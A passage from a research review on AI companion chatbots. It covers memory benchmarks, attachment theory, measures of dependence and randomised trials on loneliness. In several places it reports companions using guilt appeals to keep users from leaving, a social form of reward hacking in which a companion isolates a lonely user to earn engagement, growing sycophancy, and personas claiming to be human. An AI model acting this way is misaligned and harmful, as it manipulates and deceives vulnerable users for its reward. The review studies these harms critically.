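Organising the conversation history helps even when the model could read all of it. Fang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 either the full history or ZifaMem's selection from it. The selection raised the model's accuracy on questions about persona from 56% to 80%. Across four models, it raised ratings of emotional intelligence by 11%. An AI judge did the scoring. The company behind ZifaMem ran the study, but the team also reported that Mem0, an existing general-purpose system, did equally well on the main comparison, and that an extra module simulating the companion's moods brought no measurable benefit once the memory was in place.

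### Forgotten, stale and invented memories

Zhu and Wu's system nearly solves the two most widely used of the older memory tests, correctly answering 95.6% of the questions in LongMemEval and 93.6% in LoCoMo. However, in *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) calculate that 85% of LongMemEval's questions and 94% of LoCoMo's test recall of a fact from just one or two earlier sessions.

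Their own test, Memora, follows ten invented people whose preferences, activities and goals keep changing. Its longest version covers three months, and a question there draws on 28 earlier sessions on average. The score for each answer also penalises outdated facts:

$$\text{score} = \max\big(0,\ P - \lambda(1 - F)\big)$$

$P$ is the share of the necessary current facts that the answer includes, $F$ is the share of outdated facts it avoids, and $\lambda$ is the proportion of all these facts that are outdated. If a good answer needs three current facts and should avoid one outdated fact, an answer that includes all four scores $1 - 0.25 \times 1 = 0.75$.

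On recall questions, the best memory system scored 72 out of 100 after a week of conversations and 41 after three months. Mem0 fell from 40 to 20. GPT-5.2, which had no memory system and read as much of the history as would fit, scored 25 and 23. On questions that required combining facts, such as working out what was left of a monthly budget, no system scored above 11 after three months.

The memory systems all used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, to write their answers, so a better model might do more with the same memories. The simulated users also chat unusually often, with about 2,000 sessions in three months, or 22 a day.

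Uddin and colleagues read 75 wrong answers and found that the mistakes varied with the task. In recommendation tasks, 16 of 25 errors came from outdated memories, such as when a system suggested a historical biography to someone who had moved on to contemporary fiction. In recall tasks, 18 of 25 errors came from finding only some of the relevant memories.

In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) looked for the step at which errors arise. They checked what each system saved from a conversation, whether it revised a memory when the facts changed, and how it then answered questions:

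| System | Facts saved | Changes recorded | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 62% | 67% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 26% | 53% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 16% | 54% |
| Memobase | 15% | 5% | 35% |

(Several of the authors work for the company that makes MemOS.)

Most errors arose early, when the systems were saving information. They usually failed to record a change at all, often because they had never saved the original fact. They changed a memory to something false in about 1% of cases or fewer. A forgotten event and an outdated fact can therefore have the same cause. If a companion chatbot never records that a user has left her husband, it may later ask how he is.

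Invented memories can begin with the chatbot's own mistakes. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the assistant says it remembers that the user's friends Linda and Mark supported her. She thanks it and mentions Linda and Joseph, but the memory system saves Mark. The team also had the assistant mention false details that the user didn't comment on. MemOS, which saved the most true facts, also saved more than half of these false ones. Mem0 saved 43% of them. Memobase saved only 19%, but it saved very few facts of any kind.

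*ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on emotional support for 18 fictional users, whose conversations stretched over 15 months on average. Without access to earlier conversations, the models tended to make up experiences for the user. Retrieving old messages made the replies more accurate, but the models still had trouble with the order of events and changes in the user's feelings.

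A chatbot's memories of a user's feelings carry an extra risk because they are often interpretations. *FTA-Mem* (2026) warns that a wrong or exaggerated reading of a user's emotions can persist across sessions and affect later replies. For example, a companion that saves "she is depressed" after a user has one bad evening may treat her as depressed for months.

Better memory probably brings people closer to a companion. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a public health service, CareCall, whose long-term memory made its check-in calls feel more familiar and led people to disclose more about their health. But the models in *ES-MemEval* needed memory mainly to personalize their replies. They could offer emotional support fairly well with general strategies, so a companion with poor memory may still be comforting.

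### In character, truthful and safe

A companion that stays in character and remembers everything can still deceive users about what it is, or respond badly when they are in danger. The usual measures of consistency don't detect either failure, and can even give it a good score. Suppose Mina's persona says she is a 24-year-old woman, and a user sincerely asks whether she is human. The drift formula may count "Yes, of course" as perfectly stable and "No, I'm an AI" as drift. If the user then says he wants to die, a teasing reply would be in character, so it could also score well.

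A chatbot can stay in character and still be truthful about being a machine. When Fraile Navarro's software sent the persona on every turn, the agent answered as Paul in all 17 sessions where he asked who was speaking, and it also named the Claude model it ran on. Staying in character conflicts with truthfulness when the character has a human life story, as when Qwen claimed to come from São Paulo.

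A fix that serves one goal can undermine another. Ding and colleagues remind the model that it has no "relational opinions about the user". This reminder suits a programming assistant, but it would stop a companion from acting as the user's friend. Activation capping made replies to distressed users safer by pulling the model towards the Assistant. The same cap might take away some of the warmth or mischief that a companion's users want, though Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

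A developer could apply such a cap only when a user seems to be in danger, or write the persona so that Mina then stops teasing and urges the user to get help. Either change would count as drift on a test that only compares her answers with earlier ones, so a test of a companion has to score character, truthfulness and safety separately.

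## Theories of attachment to chatbots and ways of measuring dependence

A chatbot with a stable character and a good memory gives people more to bond with, but psychologists disagree about what kind of bond people form. Most of their theories come from research on relationships with parents, friends, lovers and television stars, and the theories differ on which features of the chatbot create the bond.

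### Politeness, secrets and newsreaders

The simplest explanation for attachment to chatbots is that people can't help treating a talking machine as a person. Experiments since the 1990s have shown that people apply social rules to computers in response to even slight cues, although they know that computers aren't human. For example, Clifford Nass's group at Stanford found that people rated a computer more favourably when it asked for the rating itself than when a different computer asked.

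This explains why people thank ChatGPT, but not why someone prefers one companion to every other chatbot. Theories of self-disclosure attribute this preference to shared history. One person reveals something slightly private, the other responds in kind, and if both feel safe they go on to more sensitive subjects. A chatbot can take part if it remembers what the user said and has a life story to share in return. XiaoIce, for example, claimed to have been rejected on the same day as its user. If these theories are right, closeness should grow over weeks. However, some surveys have found lower well-being among people who disclose a lot to chatbots.

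Psychologists use the term "parasocial" for one-sided ties, such as a viewer's sense of knowing a newsreader. *Effects of attractions and social attributes on peoples' usage intention* applies the idea to chatbots. In the study, people who found a chatbot more attractive had stronger parasocial interaction with it, and those with stronger parasocial interaction also felt more supported and depended on the chatbot more. Unlike a newsreader, though, a chatbot replies. Whether the tie is still one-sided depends on whether replies are enough to make it mutual or the other party also has to care.

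Self-expansion theory holds that people want to extend their abilities and outlook, and do so partly by taking on those of a partner. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, applied the theory to survey answers from 467 American and British adults who used AI for social purposes. They found five groups, ranging from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people with an intimate bond. Usefulness and closeness tended to go together, and people could feel very close to an AI without believing that it had feelings. But three-quarters of the participants described a general assistant such as ChatGPT, so the link between usefulness and closeness may be weaker among users of dedicated companions.

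Being in one of the closer groups was strongly associated with feeling cared for in the relationship, but only weakly with loneliness. A companion may therefore satisfy someone during a conversation without changing how lonely they feel the rest of the time.

### A companion that seems to need its user

Attachment theory began as an account of why infants cling to their caregivers. Children seek out a protector when stressed, and adults do something similar with partners and close friends. Such a bond has four signs: people try to stay close to the other person, turn to them for comfort when upset (a safe haven), draw enough security from them to explore (a secure base), and suffer when separated from them.

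De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that people's bonds with AI companions show all four signs of attachment, and unusually strongly. He attributes this to companions combining features that other objects of attachment have only in part. A friend understands us but is sometimes busy or judgmental, and a treasured object is always there but doesn't respond. A companion responds, seems to understand, validates the user's feelings and is available at any hour.

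As evidence of closeness, he cites a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. Several of the studies he relies on are his own. He accepts that the evidence for a secure base is the weakest of the four.

His more original idea is that a companion can also draw on people's urge to protect someone who seems distressed. It can trigger this urge by acting hurt when the user says goodbye. One line he quotes is "I exist solely for you, remember?" A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who appears to need them.

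De Freitas derives two predictions that his paper does not test. If experimenters make people more attached to a companion, for instance by having it confide in them, guilt appeals should keep them talking longer. If companions draw people away from friends, feeling responsible for the AI should explain part of that withdrawal, even after researchers account for the comfort the AI provides.

Attachment theory also predicts who will become most involved. People with high attachment anxiety worry about rejection, and a study described in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* found that they reported more problematic use of chatbots. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 companion users to test a model in which attachment insecurity and stage of life affect how strongly loneliness leads to intimacy with an AI.

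Taken strictly, the theories imply that different changes would weaken the bond:

| Theory | Features mainly responsible | Change that should weaken the bond |
|---|---|---|
| Social rules | Name, voice, turn-taking | Fewer human-like cues |
| Self-disclosure | Memory, a life story to share | Forgetting what the user confided |
| Parasocial ties | Attractive, consistent persona | A change of character |
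| Self-expansion | Knowledge, usefulness, new ideas | Having nothing new to offer |
| Attachment | Constant availability, agreement, reliable comfort | Repeatedly failing to comfort the user |
| Caregiving | Apparent need | Being visibly fine without the user |

A consistent persona matters a great deal for parasocial ties but hardly at all for the social rules people apply to chatbots. Attachment theory distinguishes a strong bond from an anxious one. People tend to feel secure with someone they can rely on. If the other person responds unpredictably, they may seek more and more reassurance, which psychologists call hyperactivation. De Freitas suggests that updates which disrupt a companion's support, or bad responses in a crisis, could have this effect. If so, a consistent companion might create a stronger bond and be more painful to lose, but cause less anxiety while the relationship lasts.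 Whether a study found that consistency increases dependence would then depend on which part of dependence it measured.

### What the questionnaires ask

The crudest measure of dependence is the amount of use, such as hours a week. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people with similar amounts of use may be using a chatbot for casual enjoyment, for extra reassurance or as a main way of managing their feelings.

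Researchers measure attachment by asking users about their bond with the AI. The AI Attachment Scale has 15 items on emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and treating AI with respect or moral consideration. Its developers tested it on 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States, according to Singapore Management University's Research@SMU (2026). Sahandi and Banks used a quicker measure, in which users choose from seven pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees to show how close they feel to the AI. Researchers use separate statements, such as "I think AI is alive", to measure the tendency to see AI as human.

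Questionnaires on problematic use ask about control and consequences instead, for instance whether someone has tried to cut back and failed. Emotional dependence has some of both, and a single score can hide the mixture. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, asked 666 adults in China to rate six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). (They mention five statements in their introduction but six in their methods.)

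Consider two invented users. Ana talks to the same companion for twenty minutes every night, feels that it knows her and would miss it badly. Ben spends four hours a night on role-play with whichever character is popular, doesn't care about any of them and keeps arriving late for work. They might answer like this:

| What the statement is about | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Finding it hard to cut down | 1 | 7 |
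| Distress without access | 5 | 4 |
| Continuing despite harm | 1 | 6 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 7 | 1 |
| Relying on it for emotional stability | 6 | 2 |
| Putting it before talking to people | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Ana and Ben have identical dependence scores, but Ana would score high on an attachment scale and low on a scale of problematic use, while Ben would show the opposite pattern.

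Overlap between questionnaires can also inflate the links between the things they measure. Liu and colleagues found that people who saw the AI as more human-like were more dependent on it (β = 0.385, after accounting for how far it met their psychological needs). Some of this link may arise because the questionnaires on human-likeness and dependence both ask whether the AI understands the user.

They also estimated an indirect link through psychological needs such as connection and autonomy. Seeing the AI as human-like went with greater need satisfaction (0.569), which went with greater dependence (0.317). Multiplying the two gives

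$$0.569 \times 0.317 = 0.180.$$

This is the standardised size of the indirect link. But a one-time survey can't show which of the three variables came first, and Liu and colleagues draw no causal conclusions.

Some dependence has little to do with feelings. A student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT relies on it differently from a widow who can't sleep without talking to it. The same research group produced the AI Attachment Scale and a separate scale for dependency on generative AI, but many studies distinguish attachment from dependence less carefully. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) examined 22 empirical studies of engagement with and dependence on conversational AI and judged the evidence only moderate in six and weaker in the other 16.

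### Grief or withdrawal

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots from 2010 to 2025 to check whether they showed attachment or addiction under strict definitions of both. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes their critical review, which was published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers judged attachment by the four signs from the classic theory, and addiction by loss of control, neglect of other priorities, or continued use despite real harm. They concluded that people can form meaningful connections with such systems, but that the studies did not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

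In one of the 12, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. This is good evidence that they found it comforting, but it doesn't show that they would suffer if they lost it or struggle to stop using it.

The review doesn't show that such attachment never occurs. The team had lost the records of its original database search and had to reconstruct the set of studies, which it calls non-exhaustive. Some of the technology reviewed was also much less capable than today's companions.

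De Freitas reaches the opposite conclusion about attachment largely because he accepts a different kind of evidence. He finds each of the four signs of attachment in at least one study, often with different people and apps. This evidence makes attachment plausible, but it doesn't show that any one person's bond with a companion has all four. A deeper difficulty is that an attachment figure in the classic theory is stronger and wiser than the person it protects, whereas *Human-AI attachment* describes AI as unconditionally obedient and willing to stay at the bottom of the social hierarchy.

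The word "addiction" is equally disputed. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that some researchers apply psychiatric criteria for behavioural addictions to generative AI, although no official diagnosis exists. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, object that there is too little evidence of harmful consequences or impaired functioning. Questionnaires can make dependence look common. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites one that classed 76% of 1,000 users as lightly to moderately dependent. Such a broad category may describe something real, but doctors can't use it to identify who needs help.

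Treuer and Incze (2026) defend the addiction framework in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*. They argue from early clinical observations that intensive use may destabilise vulnerable people. This is a reason for further study, but it does not yet prove an addiction.

Researchers can cite the same event as evidence of attachment or of dependence. When Replika removed erotic role-play, many users reacted with grief and anger. De Freitas counts this as separation distress, a sign of attachment. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares it to withdrawal, while saying that it may not be clinically diagnosable. One way to tell attachment from dependence would be to offer users an equally good replacement chatbot. Dependent users would usually accept it, as smokers usually accept another brand, but attached users would still miss the original.

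### Harm without a diagnosis

Other researchers look for harm without first settling whether a user is attached or addicted. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial that proposes the term "AI attachment dysregulation", treats difficulty adapting a bond when circumstances change as the warning sign, rather than the strength of the bond. If a companion's personality changed, a deeply attached user might adjust after a few sad weeks, while someone with a weaker bond might spend months trying to restore the old version and neglect everything else. The editorial offers this as a hypothesis, and researchers would still have to show that inflexibility predicts lasting distress better than existing measures do.

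*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) starts from the product instead of the user, and proposes links between features such as badly chosen training objectives and harms such as reduced autonomy, deception and poorer human relationships. A companion that makes a user feel guilty for going to bed interferes with her choice, even if she sleeps well and would not be classed as addicted by any test.

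I find this a persuasive reason to change a manipulative design without waiting for a diagnosis. Measurement is still necessary, because someone has to show that a feature harms people and how many it affects. Separate questions about lost sleep, lost friendships and failed attempts to stop are more useful for this than a single "dependence" score.

### When approval is the reward

*Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) also discusses badly chosen training objectives. Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well without doing what its designers intended. Kirk and colleagues describe a social version, in which an AI uses social and emotional cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions so that it earns short-term rewards, such as long conversations or good ratings, while harming the user's long-term well-being. This can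 happen without any intention to manipulate, because training strengthens whatever earned the reward.

Suppose a lonely user rates each evening's conversation with her companion chatbot from 1 to 5. One version comforts her and encourages her to ring a friend. She gives it 5 each time, but as her friendships recover she talks to it only three evenings a week, so its weekly total is 15. Another version comforts her and tells her that nobody else understands her. She gives it 4 each time but talks to it every evening, so its total is 28. Training on the weekly total favours the second version, although she rates each conversation lower.

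Training on the average rating would favour the first version only while her tastes stayed the same. After months of hearing that nobody else understands her, she might rate the advice to ring a friend as a 2. The companion would then get better ratings for isolating her, because it had changed what she wanted.

Alignment usually means making an AI act on people's goals and values. Kirk and colleagues call for socioaffective alignment because, they argue, a long relationship with an AI can change those goals, so a companion can't treat what the user wants now as fixed. They identify conflicts between the user's present and future interests, between influence and autonomy, and between AI company and human relationships. Some of these conflicts have no neutral answer. For example, a companion that refuses to talk after midnight for their own good also limits the user's autonomy.

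The most obvious risk is that a chatbot agrees too much. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of 58 sources, explain that training on human feedback can make a model more supportive and deferential, and therefore too agreeable in ambiguous situations. A consistent persona doesn't prevent this, because the persona can be consistently too agreeable. Users' ratings may not reveal the problem, because the conversations may have changed their standards. A developer would also need to find out how users are doing outside the chat, and check again months later.

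## Randomised experiments on loneliness and dependence

Random assignment can separate the effects of a companion chatbot from the traits of people who choose to use one. Such trials have lasted from fifteen minutes to several weeks. Some found that chatbots reduced loneliness, some found no effect, and one found growing attachment.

### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people recruited online how lonely they felt, gave them a fifteen-minute activity, and asked again. One group chatted with Jessie, a GPT-3 model whose prompt described a creative and very talkative AI companion. Another group also chatted with Jessie but believed it was a person. The rest talked to another participant, watched YouTube, or sat alone without any device.

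| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The usual measure of such a change is Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For the chatbot, with a standard deviation of about 27 points,

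$$d = \frac{33.5 - 26.8}{27} \approx 0.25.$$

Talking to a person gave 0.24, which is the basis for saying that a companion works about as well as human company. But the groups were small, and a rough calculation from the published test results puts the difference between the two drops in loneliness at 0.4 points, give or take 6.6, so either could be clearly better. The companion's advantage over YouTube is also uncertain (3.7 points, give or take 4.7). Only its advantage over doing nothing is clear, and that looks bigger because sitting alone for fifteen minutes made people lonelier.

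The human partner was also a stranger from the same recruitment site, not a friend, so the trial can't show how a chatbot companion compares with the people it might replace.

De Freitas and colleagues excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly because of a confusing comprehension question, but the results stayed significant with those people included. In the group meant to think Jessie was human, they kept only the 37% who believed it. Those people may have differed from the sceptics in other ways, so that group's large drop is hard to interpret.

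A later experiment in the same paper compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a much simpler bot. The relief from loneliness depended on how well the chatbot handled conversation, but more on whether people felt heard.

### A week of relief, one day at a time

In another experiment, people spent fifteen minutes a day for a week talking to a GPT-4 version of the companion that remembered details from earlier conversations. A control group only rated their loneliness once a day, which took about a minute and a half. In the chatbot group, 314 people finished the week, compared with 362 in the control group.

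Loneliness averaged 36.6 before each chat and 30.7 after it ($d$ = 0.20). The drop was largest on the first day and similar on the other six. After chatting, people were on average about 5.5 points less lonely than the control group, though the difference was significant on only four of the seven days.

The relief seems to have gone by the next day. The control group averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on days two, three and five, about the same as the average before chatting in the group that chatted. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups, perhaps because participants took the daily questions about how they felt as a sign of care. De Freitas later described the effect as acute relief that doesn't build up from one session to the next.

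Short-term relief still helps a person who is lonely tonight, but we would also expect to see it if people needed to come back every evening. A trial that measures loneliness just after each chat therefore can't distinguish a helpful routine from the beginning of dependence. In their review of chatbots as social partners, Li and colleagues rated the evidence that companions reduce loneliness for longer periods as still emerging.

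Human company may relieve loneliness better than a chatbot over time. De Freitas describes an experiment by R.-N. Li, Folk and colleagues in which some people texted a supportive chatbot every day and others texted a randomly chosen peer. Texting the peer reduced loneliness more. De Freitas points out that the human pairs had briefly met face to face first, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The peer may also have been a way into a wider group of friends, which no chatbot can offer. That would be an advantage of human company, whereas a developer could fix the chatbot's memory.

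### Replika against Wordle

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing Wordle and other *New York Times* word games. Giving the control group an enjoyable activity makes the comparison stricter, because almost any pleasant activity looks good against a control group that does nothing. Participants sent screenshots as proof, and those who finished the study did their assigned activity 6.6 days a week on average.

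Among the 155 who finished, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (measured by a questionnaire about friendships, belonging and daily life), or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. With fewer than 80 people per group, though, the trial would probably have missed a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, and the effects De Freitas and colleagues found were around half that size.

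The one difference was that the Replika group reported a stronger desire for social connection after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5) and after two (1.94 against 1.49), but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people. The questions were about whether someone wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to right now, so a higher score could equally mean that people felt more in need.

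The researchers had predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the games. Four weeks after the trial, 40 of 65 people in the games group said they had continued playing, and 26 were still doing so. In the Replika group, 14 of 65 had continued and 6 were still using it. This counts against the idea that companion chatbots are habit-forming for everyone who tries them. But people can form a habit without an emotional bond, as most Wordle players probably do. The researchers had also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, to protect their privacy. If closeness grows through self-disclosure, that instruction removed one of the main ways it could develop.

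Participants who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more human-like, and those who saw it as more human-like reported that it had affected their relationships more, usually for the better. Their social health scores showed no such pattern. Participants weren't randomly assigned to see Replika as human-like, so these findings are correlational. The 31 participants with the most signs of vulnerability, such as loneliness and low self-esteem, didn't report more impact than the other 47, but a real difference could go undetected in groups this small.

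### Neutral voice, engaging voice

The best-known trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, exchanging more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic chatbot use.

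Random assignment made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. The engaging voice did not make people more dependent than the neutral one, and talking about personal matters did not make them lonelier than talking about other topics. The assignments did change the conversations.

Participants who used the chatbot more than the trial required did consistently worse, whichever group they were in. They chose the extra use themselves, so, as in a survey, this link can't show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes. Guingrich and Graziano, describing the trial's published results, report that the links with heavier use were between 0.03 and 0.06 in size, which is very small if these are standardised coefficients.

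The first-draft averages across all groups need similar care. Participants ended the month slightly less lonely, and also spending slightly less time with people, but everyone used ChatGPT, so there is no group to show what would have happened without it. (OpenAI's own report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), presents the trial alongside an analysis of over three million ordinary ChatGPT conversations.)

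The trial found no difference between the voices, but this doesn't prove that a chatbot's manner is harmless. With about 327 people for each mode, the trial had a good chance of detecting only differences between two modes of at least about 0.2 standard deviations, or somewhat less after accounting for people's starting scores. Both voices also belonged to the same helpful assistant, so a stronger test would compare a chatbot that tries to be a friend with one that avoids doing so.

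### Making a chatbot more or less of a friend

Hannah Rose Kirk, who had proposed socioaffective alignment, led the trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Her team made five versions of one model, Llama 3.1, that differed in how much they sought a relationship with the user. The friendliest versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences, confided in the user and showed interest in them. The coldest were formal and behaved like a tool.

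The researchers changed the model's activations, because users can talk a chatbot out of its prompt. They collected pairs of replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. Training then found a vector $v$ that made the first kind more likely when added to the activations and the second more likely when subtracted:

$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the model's activations at one layer and $\lambda$ is the dose, set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. If one number in $h$ is 2.0 and the matching number in $v$ is 0.6, the friendliest version uses 2.6, the next 2.3, the unmodified model 2.0 and the coldest 1.4. When simulated users demanded a different style, prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

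The trial recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census for age, gender and race. They talked to their version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either their own lives or British politics, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered previous conversations.

The table shows differences in points on scales from 0 to 100. The first column compares the two friendly versions with the two cold ones, and an asterisk marks differences that could easily be chance:

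| | Friendly minus cold | Personal minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 | +0.6* |
| It was helpful | +0.2* | −4.3 |
| It understood me | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| I relied on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| I was comfortable sharing personal things | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| I'll seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| It was more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

The chatbot's manner therefore made people feel closer to it, but their reliance and self-disclosure depended more on what they talked about. Someone who confides in a plain assistant every day could come to rely on it more than someone who discusses tax policy with a charming one.

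Engagement and attachment were highest at a friendliness setting of $\lambda = 0.5$ and lower at $\lambda = 1$, perhaps because constant displays of emotion from a machine put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models from various companies, and the typical one released in 2025 corresponded to a $\lambda$ of about 0.28, already well on the friendly side.

### Liking it less and missing it more

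In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people found the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. This matters for training because developers often collect ratings from single conversations, when friendliness appeals most.

Each week, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". On this measure, by contrast, those with a friendly version scored 6.0 points higher on average. Scores rose in every group, and slightly faster with friendlier versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Some may also have been sorry to lose a pleasant paid task, though that wouldn't explain why the friendly versions produced more sadness.

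At the end of the month-long trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, but 44% did it. In a separate trial in which 1,506 people had only one session, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, or roughly 28% of people. Kirk and colleagues ran the trials separately, so people weren't randomly assigned to one or the other. Within the month-long trial, the friendly versions as a group got about as many goodbyes as the cold versions, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest one. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

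Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they liked the AI less over the month but were sadder when the week's conversations ended. They estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly version rather than a cold one, one more person develops this pattern. For friendly versions with personal topics, compared with cold versions and politics, the figure is one in 11:

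$$\frac{1}{\text{risk with one} - \text{risk with the other}} = \frac{1}{0.09} \approx 11$$

The word "dependency" is too strong for this classification, which uses only the direction of each change. Someone whose liking fell from 90 to 88 and whose sadness rose from 10 to 12 would count. Liking also fell faster with the friendly versions because it started higher, which by itself puts more people in this category. The finding is an early warning sign, but it provides little evidence about whether people struggled to stop using the chatbots.

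Four weeks of friendliness neither helped nor harmed people's well-being. The difference between friendly and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05, and 0.04 for social health, with a margin of 0.06. These are precise estimates, so a large average effect at this dose is unlikely. People who discussed their own lives ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the people who had only one session, they were no worse off, while the politics group had improved. (The published interval for that improvement, 0.08 to 0.25, isn't centred on the published estimate of 0.09, so one of the figures is probably wrong.)

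### Warmth, flattery and consistency

The steering vector changed the model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as well as its warmth. The model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% as the vector's strength rose from −1.5 to 1.5, a wider range than in the trial. People may therefore have bonded with a chatbot that agreed with them, and the trial can't show how they would have felt about a warm chatbot that disagreed with them.

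The trial also did not vary how consistent the persona was. Each version kept the same level of friendliness all month, so the cold ones were as consistent as the friendly ones. The difference between them suggests that consistency alone is not enough to create attachment.

The memory condition was the closest thing to a test of consistency. Half the participants had a chatbot that received summaries of earlier conversations, including anything it had said about its own identity, so that it could stay consistent. The other half had a chatbot that started afresh every day. Participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 with the summaries and 33 without them. Memory also made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend (by 3.0 points), but it had little effect on most outcomes, including how engaging people found the chatbot.

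This is weak evidence against the fear that consistency itself makes people dependent, because friendly versions without memory also gave people a false sense that the chatbot remembered them, and ten minutes a day may not expose many contradictions. None of these trials tested the idea directly by keeping warmth and agreement the same and varying only how often the chatbot contradicts its own life story or changes character.

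### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies compare companions with different alternatives. A companion did better than sitting alone, about as well as a chat with a stranger, and no better than word games over three weeks. De Freitas also cites a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion became less lonely than students without it. For someone deciding whether to download Replika, the relevant comparison is with what they would otherwise do with that time.

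A trial's result can also depend on when researchers measure loneliness, since a companion chatbot could easily reduce loneliness just after a chat without reducing it at the end of a month. The choice of questionnaire can also affect the result. In a five-week trial that Guingrich and Graziano describe, people whom researchers encouraged to use chatbots for emotional support became more attached to them but no more dependent on them.

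Kirk and colleagues' findings may not conflict with those of MIT and OpenAI. If answers about sadness had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a guess, a 6-point effect would be 0.2 standard deviations. That is about the smallest difference between voices that the MIT and OpenAI trial could reliably detect. Kirk and colleagues also used a sharper contrast and compared about 800 people on each side.

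Most trials used volunteers who had agreed to talk to a chatbot for money, which is very different from seeking out a companion and staying with it for years. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, a third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied people who already had AI companions. For four weeks, 110 of them talked to a generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, their views of it were becoming more like their views of their own companions, and their opinion of their companion strongly predicted their opinion of the chatbot.

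Hwang and colleagues had no comparison group, so their study can't show what caused the change. It does suggest that committed users are ready to bond with a chatbot from the start, even without a carefully designed persona. Recruited volunteers may lack that readiness, so the average effect across them could be close to zero even if a few became very attached.

Trials also set the amount of use, or at least a minimum, so participants can't freely choose how long to chat, which is the choice that worries people most. If someone has to chat for ten minutes, researchers can't tell whether she would have stopped after five or continued for hours. One way around this is to randomly assign existing users to stop, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT, but none of these trials has yet done this with committed users of companion chatbots.

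### Harms that a month is too short to show

Rare harms are almost invisible in a trial. Suppose a companion triggers a severe crisis in one user in 10,000 each month. The chance of seeing at least one case among 2,028 participants is

$$1 - 0.9999^{2028} \approx 0.18.$$

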